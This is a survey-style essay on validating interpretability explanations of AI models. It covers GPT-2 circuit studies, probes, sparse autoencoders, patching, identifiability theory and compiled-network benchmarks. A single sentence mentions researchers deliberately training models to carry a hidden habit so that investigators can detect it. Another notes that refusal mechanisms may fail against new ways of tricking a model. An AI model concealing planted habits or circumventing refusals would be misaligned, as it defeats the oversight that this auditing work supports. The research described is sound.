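# Validating Explanations of AI Models: Tests, Tools and Outside Expertise

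## What an explanation of a model claims, and the methods that produce it

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain why a trained model behaves as it does. Most current models are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic whose settings, called weights, are learned in training rather than chosen by a programmer. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design the training but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms that result. Researchers therefore break a finished network into parts, propose what each part does, and then check the proposal. They need to check carefully because a detailed and convincing explanation can still be wrong.

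### One sentence about Mary and John

GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, usually continues the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for coming next. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how the model picks the right name. Across 100,000 sentences of this pattern, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reused the task, partly because the answer is a single token, which makes success easy to score, and partly because there was already a detailed account to compare against.

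GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads. An attention head moves information between positions in the text. At each position, it divides a fixed amount of weight, called "attention", among the tokens so far and brings in information mainly from those with the most weight. The heads add their results to a running list of numbers at each position, called the residual stream. The model computes the logits from the final state of this stream. A network's activations are all the numbers it computes while processing an input.

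According to Wang and colleagues, the model's answer comes mainly from 26 of these heads, which together find the names in the sentence (Mary, John, John), discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Three late heads, the "name movers", supply "Mary". Four earlier heads turn the name movers' attention away from "John", and still earlier heads detect that "John" has already appeared.

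### Four strengths of claim

"These heads supply 'Mary'" can mean at least four different things.

The explanation may only describe a correlation between activity in these heads and the name. Wang and colleagues found that the name movers placed an average of 0.59 of their attention on the correct name, and that the more attention a head gave to a name, the more strongly its output pointed towards that name (a correlation above 0.81). A head that only copied a result computed elsewhere in the model could show the same pattern.

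A predictive claim adds that the pattern also holds for sentences that weren't used to find it. Someone who knows the pattern could look at the heads' attention on a new sentence and predict the model's answer. That is more useful, but not very impressive in this case, because anyone who reads English could predict the answer from the sentence alone.

A causal claim about the heads is that changing them changes the answer. Wang and colleagues replaced a name mover's output on the original sentence with its output on a sentence containing three unrelated names, and the model's preference for "Mary" dropped sharply. But when they knocked out all three name movers at once, the preference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over their role. The results differ because the first experiment held the other heads at their usual values, while the second let them change in response. The name movers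 therefore supply "Mary" in the intact model, but the answer does not depend on them. A loosely worded causal claim does not distinguish between supplying the answer and being necessary for it.

The mechanistic claim, that a model runs a particular algorithm and that specific heads perform its steps, is the most ambitious. It also implies how the model should behave on untested sentences. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, then a text that repeats both names should confuse it. Wang and colleagues inserted a remark such as "Mary had a good day" before John hands over the drink. The model scored the wrong name higher 23.4% of the time, against 0.7% normally. When the inserted remark mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors. This is decent but not decisive evidence. The researchers conceded that someone could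 have found such sentences without knowing the circuit, and that they did not fully understand what the heads do on these sentences.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort claims in a similar way, using a ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Its rungs are association, intervention and counterfactual (what would have happened, on this very input, under a change that nobody made). Descriptive and predictive claims belong on the bottom rung and causal ones on the second. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on the next. Their worked example is a chatbot's refusal of harmful requests. If refusal correlates with the activations of some layer, a researcher may say that refusal can be decoded there, but not that the layer computes it. If altering those activations changes how often the model refuses, the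 researcher may say so for the conditions tested, but not that this is *the* refusal mechanism or that it will hold up against new ways of tricking the model. Joshi and colleagues complain that papers often report bottom-rung evidence in the language of the higher rungs. With most of the methods below, it is easy to draw stronger conclusions than the evidence supports.

### The methods and what comes out of them

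Input attribution scores each piece of the input by its influence on the output. A common version computes a gradient, which measures how much the output would change if that piece of the input changed slightly. The result is a heat map over the words. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, point out that such maps are based on the assumption that the parts of an input contribute independently of each other. This assumption fails in the Mary and John sentence, because whether the first "Mary" is the answer depends on which name appears again later. Even a perfect heat map leaves out everything that happens between the words and the answer.

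A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from activations. A researcher collects activations from many sentences with known labels, such as whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause, and fits a weighted sum that separates the two groups. This gives an accuracy figure and a direction in the space of activations. High accuracy shows that a simple classifier can extract the information from the activations, but the information may be left over from earlier processing and not used by any later layer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore recommend, in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, using probes to suggest hypotheses but not to settle them.

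The model's last step uses a matrix *W* to convert the final state of the residual stream into logits. The logit lens applies the same matrix to the state *h* at a middle layer, computing *Wh*, to get a ranked list of the tokens the model would predict if it stopped there. Applied at each layer to the Mary and John sentence, it would show where "Mary" overtakes "John". However, middle layers may not store information in the format that the last step requires. A variant called the tuned lens learns a correction for each layer, but training it to match the model's final output may make it miss the intermediate steps that made the middle layers interesting.

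Sparse autoencoders, or SAEs, address a different problem. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and the usual explanation is that networks pack more concepts into their activations than there are dimensions to hold them, as overlapping directions. An SAE is a small extra network that rewrites an activation *h* as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, where a feature is a direction that is taken to stand for one concept. Its first half computes a list *z* of feature strengths, and its second half, *D*, rebuilds the activation from that list. In the standard form, training minimises

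‖*h* − *D*(*z*)‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises the total strength of the active features, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. For each token, the SAE produces a short list of numbered features and their strengths. A person, or more often now a language model, labels a feature after reading the texts on which it is most active. An explanation from an SAE therefore contains two claims, that the feature is a real unit of the model's computation and that the label fits it. Either claim can be wrong even if the other is right.

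Ablation and activation patching are experiments on the network itself. The researcher runs the model on an input *x*, replaces the activations of some components *S* with other values, lets the rest of the computation go on, and records the change in a measure *M* of the output:

effect of *S* = *M*(normal run) − *M*(run with *S* replaced)

Here *M* might be the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Ablation uses a neutral replacement, such as zero or an average. Activation patching, in the strict sense, uses the component's value from another input, and path patching replaces values only along chosen connections between components. The measured effect is always relative to the replacement, so the choice matters a good deal. Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results, possibly because later parts of the network rely on the usual average. They switched to averages over sentences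 with three different names, which preserve the grammar but remove the information about who is mentioned twice.

Circuit discovery applies such experiments to the whole network. It treats the model as a graph whose nodes are components and whose edges are the flow of information between them, and looks for a small subgraph, called a circuit, that carries out the task. Wang and colleagues worked back from the output largely by hand. A later procedure, ACDC (automatic circuit discovery), also starts at the output, patches one edge at a time and deletes every edge whose effect falls below a threshold. Edge attribution patching is much faster because it estimates all the effects together from gradients, but the estimates are approximate. With both methods, a person still has to work out what the remaining heads do. In a newer approach, researchers replace part of the network with a stand-in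 built from sparse features and trace how one feature influences another for a single prompt. The nodes can then have readable labels, but the graph describes the stand-in, so it applies to the original model only to the extent that the stand-in resembles it.

The newest tools describe activations in words. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about the activations of a target model, the model under study. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, save an activation *v* from the target and write the oracle a prompt that contains a placeholder and a question, for instance whether the sentiment is positive. Near the start of the oracle's computation they add *v* at the placeholder, rescaled to match the size of the activation *h* already there:

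*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ · *v*/‖*v*‖

The oracle then answers in ordinary language. It learns from about a million examples of three kinds: questions about instructions given to the target model, yes-or-no questions about a text, and tasks that involve guessing the tokens just before or after the activations. Because the correct answer is always known from the text, an oracle might reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that, which *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls text inversion. A correct answer would then reveal nothing about how the target model had interpreted the text.

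*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes natural-language autoencoders, which are trained without known answers. Each uses two copies of the target model. The verbaliser turns an activation *h* into a passage of text *z*, and the reconstructor produces a reconstruction of the activation from the text alone. Training reduces the average of ‖*h* − reconstruction from *z*‖², so a description counts as good if the activation can be rebuilt from it. This objective does not require the text to be true, or even legible. The text stays legible because both copies are first trained on summaries of ordinary text, and because of a further penalty during training. The researchers applied the tool to Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 as it read the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had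 to grab it". The description of the activation at the end of the line suggested that the model was already planning to rhyme on "rabbit". It also included the quotation "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

The false claim about a white jacket is easy to catch because anyone can check it against the couplet. A false claim about the model's plans would look the same to a reader but, as Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges, would be harder to verify.

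Jacovi and Goldberg use the standard terms for two qualities of an explanation. It is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. An explanation can have either quality without the other, and the dangerous case is a plausible explanation that is not faithful. They imagine a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's real reasoning.

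An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the more plausible-looking content words and make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning. A panel of readers also cannot certify that an explanation is faithful, because anyone who could tell would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against treating faithfulness as all-or-nothing. Every explanation simplifies and will therefore fail on some input, so it makes more sense to ask how faithful an explanation is for particular tasks and inputs.

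"Faithful" has a narrower meaning in work on circuits. Wang and colleagues call a circuit faithful if it performs the task about as well as the whole model when the rest of the network is knocked out. Their circuit reached 87% of the model's average preference for the right name. A cruder circuit, which left out the backup heads among others, came even closer on this measure, but it diverged from the model much sooner when the researchers removed the same heads from both. A deliberate search for damaging removals also exposed large gaps between the better circuit and the model, which suggests that matching a model's output is much easier than matching its computation.

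### Why nobody can look up the answer

Anyone who has GPT-2's weights can recompute every activation exactly, as often as they like, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. In one sense, the complete explanation is already available as more than a hundred million numbers and the rules for multiplying them, but it does not help anyone understand the model. People want a shorter description, in terms of parts and steps they can follow, which the weights do not provide.

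To explain a model, a researcher has to decide what its parts are. Sharkey and colleagues stress that networks do not divide naturally into their architectural pieces, such as neurons, heads or layers. The steps in a model's computation may be unfamiliar. A small network trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, used a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect. A model may also represent things that people have no word for.

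A model's behaviour alone does not establish which explanation of its reasoning is correct. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness rest on an unstated assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Barez and colleagues argue that models with identical behaviour can run on very different computations, one using sound general rules and another using brittle shortcuts. If they are right, tests built on that assumption can mislead. The backup heads in GPT-2 already show how much can go unnoticed inside a model when its answer stays the same. Experiments on a model's internals rule out some explanations but may still leave several that fit the evidence. Researchers call evidence "identifying" when it fits only one.

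Tests of explanations are indirect. Theorists work out the assumptions under which the evidence would support only one explanation. Some researchers build networks around an algorithm they chose, so they can check whether a method finds the known answer. Others run the same method on random or very simple systems to learn whether it produces an equally convincing explanation when there is nothing to explain. Several teams have trained models to have a hidden habit, then asked investigators who don't know the habit to find it. With ordinary models, where no answer has been planted, an explanation can still be useful if it helps someone predict what the model will do or trace why it did it. Studies of human readers measure what people take from an explanation, and cognitive science and neuroscience offer experimental designs for studying the models themselves. When a model works on chess or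 proteins, specialists in those subjects can judge whether a concept found inside it is meaningful. Language models now write explanations in bulk, so researchers have devised ways to grade them. Other laboratories can repeat a finding, preferably with shared software and a test fixed before anyone has seen the data.

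## Theory: when the evidence singles out one explanation

Suppose a network has one input, *x*, which is 0 or 1, and two internal units that each copy *x*. The output is 1 if at least one unit is 1, so it always equals *x*. A researcher who wants to know which unit produces the output fixes unit 2 at 0, finds that the output still equals *x*, and concludes that unit 1 produces it. A colleague fixes unit 1 at 0 and concludes, on equally good evidence, that unit 2 does. Repeating the two experiments on more data will never settle the disagreement.

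The evidence fits both explanations, so neither is what statisticians call identifiable. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) expresses the idea of identifiability mathematically. Its title refers to a brain-scanning study that found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead fish.

### Explanations as answers to questions

In this framework, an explanation is a simplified model that answers questions about the target model. Some questions are about ordinary behaviour, such as what the output is when *x* = 1. Others are about interventions, such as what the output would be if someone forced unit 1 to 0. Before comparing explanations, a researcher has to choose which questions count, what kinds of explanation to consider and how to score a wrong answer. The paper writes these choices as μ, a probability distribution over questions; *E*, the set of admissible explanations; and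 *D*, a measure of the discrepancy between two answers. The error of an explanation *e* is then

L(*e*) = average, over questions *q* drawn from μ, of *D*(true answer to *q*, *e*'s answer to *q*)

The true answer comes from running the network with any intervention applied. The task is identifiable if exactly one member of *E* has the lowest error, ignoring differences the researcher declared harmless in advance, such as a change of labels.

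For the two-unit network, *E* has four members: "neither unit", "unit 1", "unit 2" and "both". Each treats the units it leaves out as fixed at 0. Suppose μ contains only the question of what the output is for a given *x*, and *x* is 1 with probability *p*. "Neither unit" has an error of *p*, because its answer is always 0. The other three have no error, so the task is not identifiable.

Activation patching can tell these explanations apart. If we run the network on *x* = 1 but give unit 1 the value it has when *x* = 0, the output stays at 1, because unit 2 is still 1. According to "unit 1 does it", the output should have dropped to 0, so that explanation is wrong. "Unit 2 does it" is consistent with this result, since it implies that unit 1 makes no difference. Refuting it takes a patch in the other direction, from *x* = 1 into *x* = 0.

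| Run | Network's output | "Unit 1" | "Unit 2" | "Both" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* = 1, no patch | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *x* = 0, no patch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *x* = 1, unit 1 set to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| *x* = 0, unit 1 set to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The version in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reaches the same result by forcing each unit to 1 in turn when *x* = 0. Each patch refutes the explanation that names only the other unit. When μ gives both patches some weight, "both" is the only explanation with zero error. More generally, as long as some explanation in *E* is perfect, adding questions to μ can only shrink the set of perfect explanations, while adding candidates to *E* can only enlarge it.

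The paper distinguishes four ways an explanation can fail. Estimation error means that the result depends on chance features of the data or the random seed, or on a missing statistical correction. Misspecification means that even the best explanation in *E* fits badly, as when a researcher looks for straight-line structure that isn't there. Non-identifiability is the tie described above. The fourth is a mismatch between what was measured and what is claimed, as when someone overstates what a probe's accuracy shows. Collecting more data helps only with estimation error.

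Non-identifiability has two main sources. For probes, heat maps and sparse autoencoders, the problem is mostly underspecification, meaning that *E* is so loose that many explanations fit the same observations. The remedy is to restrict *E*. For ablation and circuit discovery, the problem is mostly overdetermination, meaning that the network really has several pathways that are each sufficient. The remedy is to ask more questions, usually with more targeted interventions. GPT-2's backup heads are a messier case than the two units because they take over only when the name movers are removed. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will expose such a pathway.

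### Two familiar scores in these terms

Circuit faithfulness fits the framework directly. *E* is the set of subgraphs of the network, and each candidate is judged by the network's output when everything outside that subgraph is ablated. *D* is often the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. In the two-unit network, faithfulness produces the three-way tie.

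Interchange-intervention accuracy, or IIA, is more demanding. It comes from causal abstraction, a theory of what it means for a network to implement a simpler algorithm. A researcher writes down the algorithm, its intermediate variables, and a mapping from each variable to the activations that hold it. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses an algorithm for sentences like the one about Mary and John. Its one intermediate variable records whether the person who acts was named first or second, and the algorithm outputs the other name.

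One test of the mapping uses a sentence in which John gives a drink, where the answer is "Mary", and a second sentence in which Mary gives the drink. In the algorithm, replacing the variable's value for the first sentence with its value for the second changes the answer from "Mary" to "John". The tester then runs the network on the first sentence, replacing the activations that supposedly hold the variable with their values from the second. If the network also switches to "John", the pair counts as a success. IIA is the share of pairs that succeed. In the framework's terms, it equals 1 − L, where μ weights every such swap equally, *E* contains the possible mappings, and *D* is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch.

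Swaps of this kind ruled out all but one explanation of the two-unit network. However, two studies show that a perfect IIA does not establish that a network runs the algorithm.

### Tens of thousands of explanations for one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network on XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so it was small enough for the researchers to list every circuit in it. They looked for explanations made of logic gates such as AND and OR. A complete explanation had to specify the combination of gates and the neurons that compute each one.

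Some interpretability methods find a circuit first and then interpret it. To test this approach, the researchers ran every circuit as a separate network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then searched for logic gates consistent with the activations of each neuron and its inputs. The circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations. Other methods start with an algorithm and search for it in the network. Using this approach, the researchers tried only two candidate formulas and found 159 mappings with a perfect IIA. Both formulas had perfect mappings, so the test did not establish which formula the network used or where in the network the computation happened.

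As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first method and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first method. These are undercounts because the researchers had to leave out the densest circuits. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

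The raw counts somewhat exaggerate the disagreement. For another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list all twelve perfect mappings, which use four formulas. Two of those formulas are the same calculation with some labels reversed, so a neuron labelled "both inputs are on" in one is labelled "not both" in the other. Other pairs of mappings have the same formula and differ only in which of two neurons computes OR, which resembles the dispute about the two units. Merging all such cases would leave far fewer explanations, though still more than one. Nobody knows whether language models have the same problem, because nobody can list all their circuits. The researchers argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should have to show why.

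### Choosing by simplicity

Scientists usually choose a theory before the data have eliminated all the others, partly by favoring theories that are simple or that predict new results. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) collect such "explanatory virtues" from the philosophy of science and define many of them mathematically. Part of their motivation is a dispute between two teams that studied the same algorithmic task and proposed incompatible mechanisms for the same model.

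Simplicity turns out to have at least three measures: the number of entities in an explanation, the length of its description in bits, and the length of the shortest program that could generate it. The measures can rank the same explanations differently. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also use an idea from the physicist David Deutsch, that a good explanation is hard to vary. They define it as a local maximum of

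log P(data | explanation) − complexity of the explanation

A small change to such an explanation either worsens the fit or adds enough complexity to cancel any improvement in fit. Another virtue, fruitfulness, is the probability that the explanation gives to data that nobody used to construct it.

These preferences do badly on the two-unit network. Before any patching, the simplest perfect explanations are "unit 1" and "unit 2", so the preference for simplicity eliminates "both", the only explanation that survives patching. "Unit 1" and "unit 2" are also hard to vary, since removing the unit ruins the fit and adding the other unit makes the explanation more complex without improving the fit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves that no preference can choose between them unless it depends on the units' names, because swapping the units leaves the network unchanged. Méloux and colleagues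 found that picking the sparsest explanation did not single out one explanation in their networks. They ask whether anyone should reject an entirely different explanation just because it has one more node.

Fruitfulness is a better criterion, because the patches supply new data that "unit 1" and "unit 2" fail to predict. But using it means running more tests, and simplicity was supposed to help when there were no more tests to run. Preferring a simple explanation as a working hypothesis is still reasonable, as long as nobody counts the preference as evidence about the network.

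### Mappings flexible enough to fit anything

Méloux and colleagues mapped each variable to particular neurons. In language models, a variable is more likely to be spread across many neurons, so researchers often use distributed alignment search, which learns an invertible function φ that re-expresses an activation *h* in new coordinates, with separate coordinates for each variable. To swap a variable, they compute φ(*h*), exchange the coordinates for that variable, and convert the result back with φ⁻¹. They usually make φ linear, in effect a rotation, and so assume that the network stores each variable along straight directions. The definition of causal abstraction does not require φ to be linear.

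Sutter and colleagues proved that if the mapping isn't restricted to linear functions, any algorithm for a task can be mapped perfectly onto any network that solves the task, under fairly mild conditions. The set of possible inputs must be countable, as it is for text. Different inputs must produce different activations in every layer, and in every layer, each possible output must have some activation that leads to it. The network also needs enough room to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order. The researchers argue that these conditions are plausible in practice, but acknowledge settings where the conditions on activations fail.

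The proof works because an activation that preserves all the information about an input uniquely identifies that input. A sufficiently complex φ can therefore act as a lookup table from activations to the values of the algorithm's variables, and φ⁻¹ can return an activation that leads to the required output. The mapping can then implement the algorithm even if the network does not.

Lookup tables of this sort might exist in theory but be impossible to learn. To find out, the researchers used a reversible neural network as φ and tried to align the algorithm for sentences about two people with Pythia, a family of open language models. The 31-million and 70-million-parameter versions never learn the task, yet the researchers could still align the algorithm with them. It also fitted models of every size perfectly when their weights were still random. In the 410-million-parameter version, an eight-layer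 φ gave a nearly perfect IIA at every stage of training, although the model began to master the task only around step 3,000. These experiments go beyond the theorem, which covers only networks that solve the task. An untrained model has no method for finding the right name, so a perfect score in these cases cannot be evidence that the model has such a method.

Another experiment shows how such mappings can distort a finding. In a small network that checks whether two pairs of items are both equal or both unequal, linear mappings fit much less well in the third layer than in the earlier ones. Researchers could take this as evidence of where the network stores the intermediate results. With a flexible φ, the difference between layers disappeared.

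An explanation can still fail the test in practice. When Sutter and colleagues trained φ on sentences with one set of names and tested it on another, IIA was low. In the equality task, IIA for an algorithm that merely copies the first item stayed near 50%, roughly the level of guessing, with every kind of mapping. The researchers suspect their φ was too small for this algorithm. The result with new names suggests testing a mapping, as a safeguard, on inputs that differ substantially from those used to train it.

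Restricting φ to linear functions also helps. In the 410-million-parameter model, linear mappings came close to a perfect score only at the end of training and roughly followed the model's own progress, as one would hope. The researchers found this intuitively appealing but could not give a formal reason for trusting it, and linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the model itself. They call the problem a dilemma: success is meaningless if mappings are unrestricted, but requiring them to be linear makes the conclusion depend on an assumption about how networks store information, which is one of the things interpretability is meant to discover. In the framework's terms, choosing which mappings to allow is a choice of *E*, and researchers should report it as an assumption.

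### Whether there is a true algorithm to find

Some philosophers would say that all this concerns only the limits of our tests, and that the network runs one particular algorithm whether or not anyone can prove it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) defend a view of this kind in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They argue that a network that performs well on new data must have captured some of the regularities in its training data, so it contains a structure that researchers can uncover. They call the ideal account of this structure the "ur-explanation". They call an explanation faithful to the extent that the intermediate activations it implies match the network's own, layer by layer.

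They support this with the "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science. Scientific theories make many new predictions that turn out to be right, which would be a miracle if the theories were not at least roughly true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt the argument to the representations inside networks and to explanations of them.

Their definition is the right standard because it excludes explanations that reach the right output by the wrong steps. But it is hard to apply to explanations that people can understand. "The heads discard the repeated name" does not imply any particular activations until someone supplies a mapping from words to numbers, and Sutter and colleagues showed how much a mapping can contribute by itself. The no miracles argument is also weak when rival explanations are equally successful. If one XOR reading predicts well but tens of thousands of others do just as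 well, its success is no reason to believe it.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly replies that someone who believes in a true algorithm needs evidence that singles it out more than anyone, because otherwise they cannot know they have found it. Such evidence may not always exist. Méloux and colleagues compare the situation to classical mechanics, whose two standard formulations, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions.

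### Whether usefulness is enough

Physicists use both formulations without worrying about which is true. Interpretability researchers could similarly accept any explanation that helps them predict or control a model, and some laboratories now take this approach. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute about whether this is enough. One group had warned that swapping activations along a learned direction can activate a normally dormant pathway and so give a false picture of the mechanism. Defenders of the method replied that its explanations still allow people to predict and manipulate the model. Both sides may be right, because they want different things from an explanation.

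The pragmatic view works well when people use an explanation under the conditions in which they tested it. It is riskier elsewhere, because explanations that agree on every tested input can disagree on new ones. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and chooses the masculine "el doctor". Suppose that in its training data all doctors are men and all men are doctors, and that a single neuron controls the masculine form. The neuron might detect doctors, in which case the model infers gender from profession and is biased. Or it might detect men, in which case its role isn't evidence of bias. The two explanations are equally useful on sentences like the training data. They differ for a woman who is a doctor, which is the case that matters to someone who wants to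 remove the bias.

Lee and colleagues therefore propose that interpretability claims meet three standards. A claim should be falsifiable, meaning that some test could prove it wrong, so that engineers can rely on it when they repair a fault. It should be reproducible, meaning that the same mechanism turns up across repeated runs and under small disturbances. And it should be predictive, so that people can anticipate failures they have not yet seen. The paper grades four families of methods:

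| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

Concept bottleneck models first predict a set of concepts chosen by experts and then base their answer on those concepts. They do well on falsifiability because an expert can correct a concept and see whether the answer improves, as experts did with a model that read knee X-rays. But the concepts often don't transfer to other tasks. Treating a model's attention weights as an explanation may suggest ideas but seldom leads to a claim that a test could refute.

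The grades are the researchers' judgements, not measurements, and the standards overlap. In discussing the translation model, the paper first includes success on unfamiliar inputs in reproducibility, but later says that both readings of the neuron are reproducible and differ only in their predictions for unfamiliar inputs. Prediction is therefore the standard that most helps make an explanation identifiable. It also gives the pragmatic view a sensible limit, under which usefulness is good evidence for an explanation when its rivals would have been less useful.

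### Stating the assumptions

Economists who estimate a policy's effect from observational data also have to make assumptions, and their field expects them to state them. Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that interpretability researchers who make causal claims should do the same. Activation patching, for instance, relies on the assumption that the patch does not activate a dormant pathway. Researchers who work on sparse autoencoders often assume that the dictionary contains the model's own basic units. That assumption looks doubtful, since a later study found that about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data.

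Lin and Liu checked ten well-known papers and found none with a section on such assumptions. Six discussed them in part and four did not state them. Five of the ten clearly used a validation score, such as faithfulness, to support a causal claim without saying what else must be true for the claim to follow, and three partly did so. The other two studied how validation scores go wrong.

One person coded these ten papers, which Lin and Liu had chosen deliberately. They then had two people code 30 papers independently, and again found no section dedicated to assumptions. Between 19 and 26 of the papers substituted a validation score for a statement of assumptions, depending on how the researchers resolved disagreements. However, the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details. An abstract would rarely mention a section on assumptions, so finding none in 30 is weak evidence about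 what the full papers contain. The coders agreed on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions for only 57% of papers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Lin and Liu accept that the exact counts depend on the coding rules and that their samples cannot show how common the problem is.

Researchers can also test an assumption without stating it. Lin and Liu note that Wang and colleagues, in their GPT-2 study, never formally state the assumption that their circuit includes every relevant pathway. But Wang and colleagues did test something close to this when they searched for damaging removals, and they reported the gaps they found. The audit is stronger evidence of poor reporting than of careless research.

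Lin and Liu propose a modest remedy. Authors would say in the abstract whether they are making a causal claim and, if so, name the strategy that supports it. In the main text they would list their assumptions, test at least one or say what finding would count against it, and explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed. Lin and Liu anticipate the objection that these sections would become boilerplate, and suggest that reviewers look for substance. They answer the objection that interpretability is engineering and not causal science by saying that engineers are free to describe their results without causal language.

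*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends that when several explanations remain, researchers report all of them, or at least describe what they have in common. Before doing any patching, the researcher and her colleague could accurately have reported that either unit is sufficient to produce the output, and that their experiments did not show whether the network relies on unit 1, unit 2 or both.

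## Tests on networks built to have a known answer

Researchers who build a network can decide in advance how it will work, then check whether an interpretability method finds the mechanism they put there. Researchers call an answer they know independently of the method "ground truth". This ground truth is a complete mechanism in some tests and much less in others.

### Compiling a program into a network

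In *Tracr* (2023), Lindner, Kramár and colleagues describe a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network used in GPT-2. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. An elementwise operation changes the value at each position without using any other position, and corresponds to a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), the type of layer that alternates with attention. A select-aggregate operation picks a set of positions and averages a value over them, which is roughly what an attention head does.

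One example program computes, at each position in a text, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter "x". Its first variable, is_x, equals 1 where the token is "x" and 0 elsewhere. Its second, frac_prevs, is the average of is_x over the current position and all earlier ones. For the text "xacx", is_x is 1, 0, 0, 1 and the output is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

The compiler first draws the program as a graph, from the tokens to is_x to frac_prevs, and lists the values each variable can take. It then translates each operation separately. The operation for is_x becomes an MLP that outputs 1 for "x" and 0 for any other token. The operation for frac_prevs becomes an attention head that averages is_x by attending evenly to the tokens so far. Next, the compiler assigns these components to layers. Attention and MLP layers have to alternate, starting with attention, so the network gets an idle attention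 layer, the MLP, the attention head and an idle MLP layer. Each variable has its own part of the residual stream, which has 14 dimensions: 12 for the input, one for is_x and one for frac_prevs. Finally, the compiler writes out the weight matrices.

Here the researchers know what each component computes, where it stores the result and which component uses it next. A circuit-discovery method should return the one working MLP and the one working head. The network also shows why a probe's accuracy is weak evidence about computation. The input gives every token its own dimension, so a probe could read off is_x before the MLP has computed it.

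However, most of the weights and activations in compiled networks are zero, and no two concepts share a dimension, so a method might succeed just by finding the parts that aren't zero. Lindner and colleagues tried compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions, which makes the concepts overlap, but components that were entirely zero stay zero.

### Training a network around a chosen circuit

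*INTERPBENCH* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) keeps the compiled circuit but uses training to find the weights. The benchmark contains 86 small transformers: 85 implement Tracr programs, and one implements a simplified version of the circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed for sentences like the one about Mary and John. For each Tracr program, the researchers built a new network with up to four attention heads per layer, more than the program needs. They matched each component of the compiled network to one in the same layer of the new network. The matched components form the intended circuit.

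Training uses pairs of inputs, *b* and *s*, and three losses. Write *N* for the new network, *P* for the compiled one and *d* for a measure of error:

L₁ = *d*(*N* on *b* with a matched component's value from *s*, *P* on *b* with the same swap)

L₂ = *d*(*N* on *b* with a leftover component's value from *s*, correct output for *b*)

L₃ = *d*(*N* on *b*, correct output for *b*)

L₁ trains the network to respond to interchange interventions as the program would. Suppose *b* is "xacx", *s* is "aaxa", and the swap replaces is_x. In the program, is_x changes from 1, 0, 0, 1 to 0, 0, 1, 0, so the output becomes 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4. The new network has to produce the same fractions when the activations of the MLP matched to is_x are replaced with those from "aaxa".

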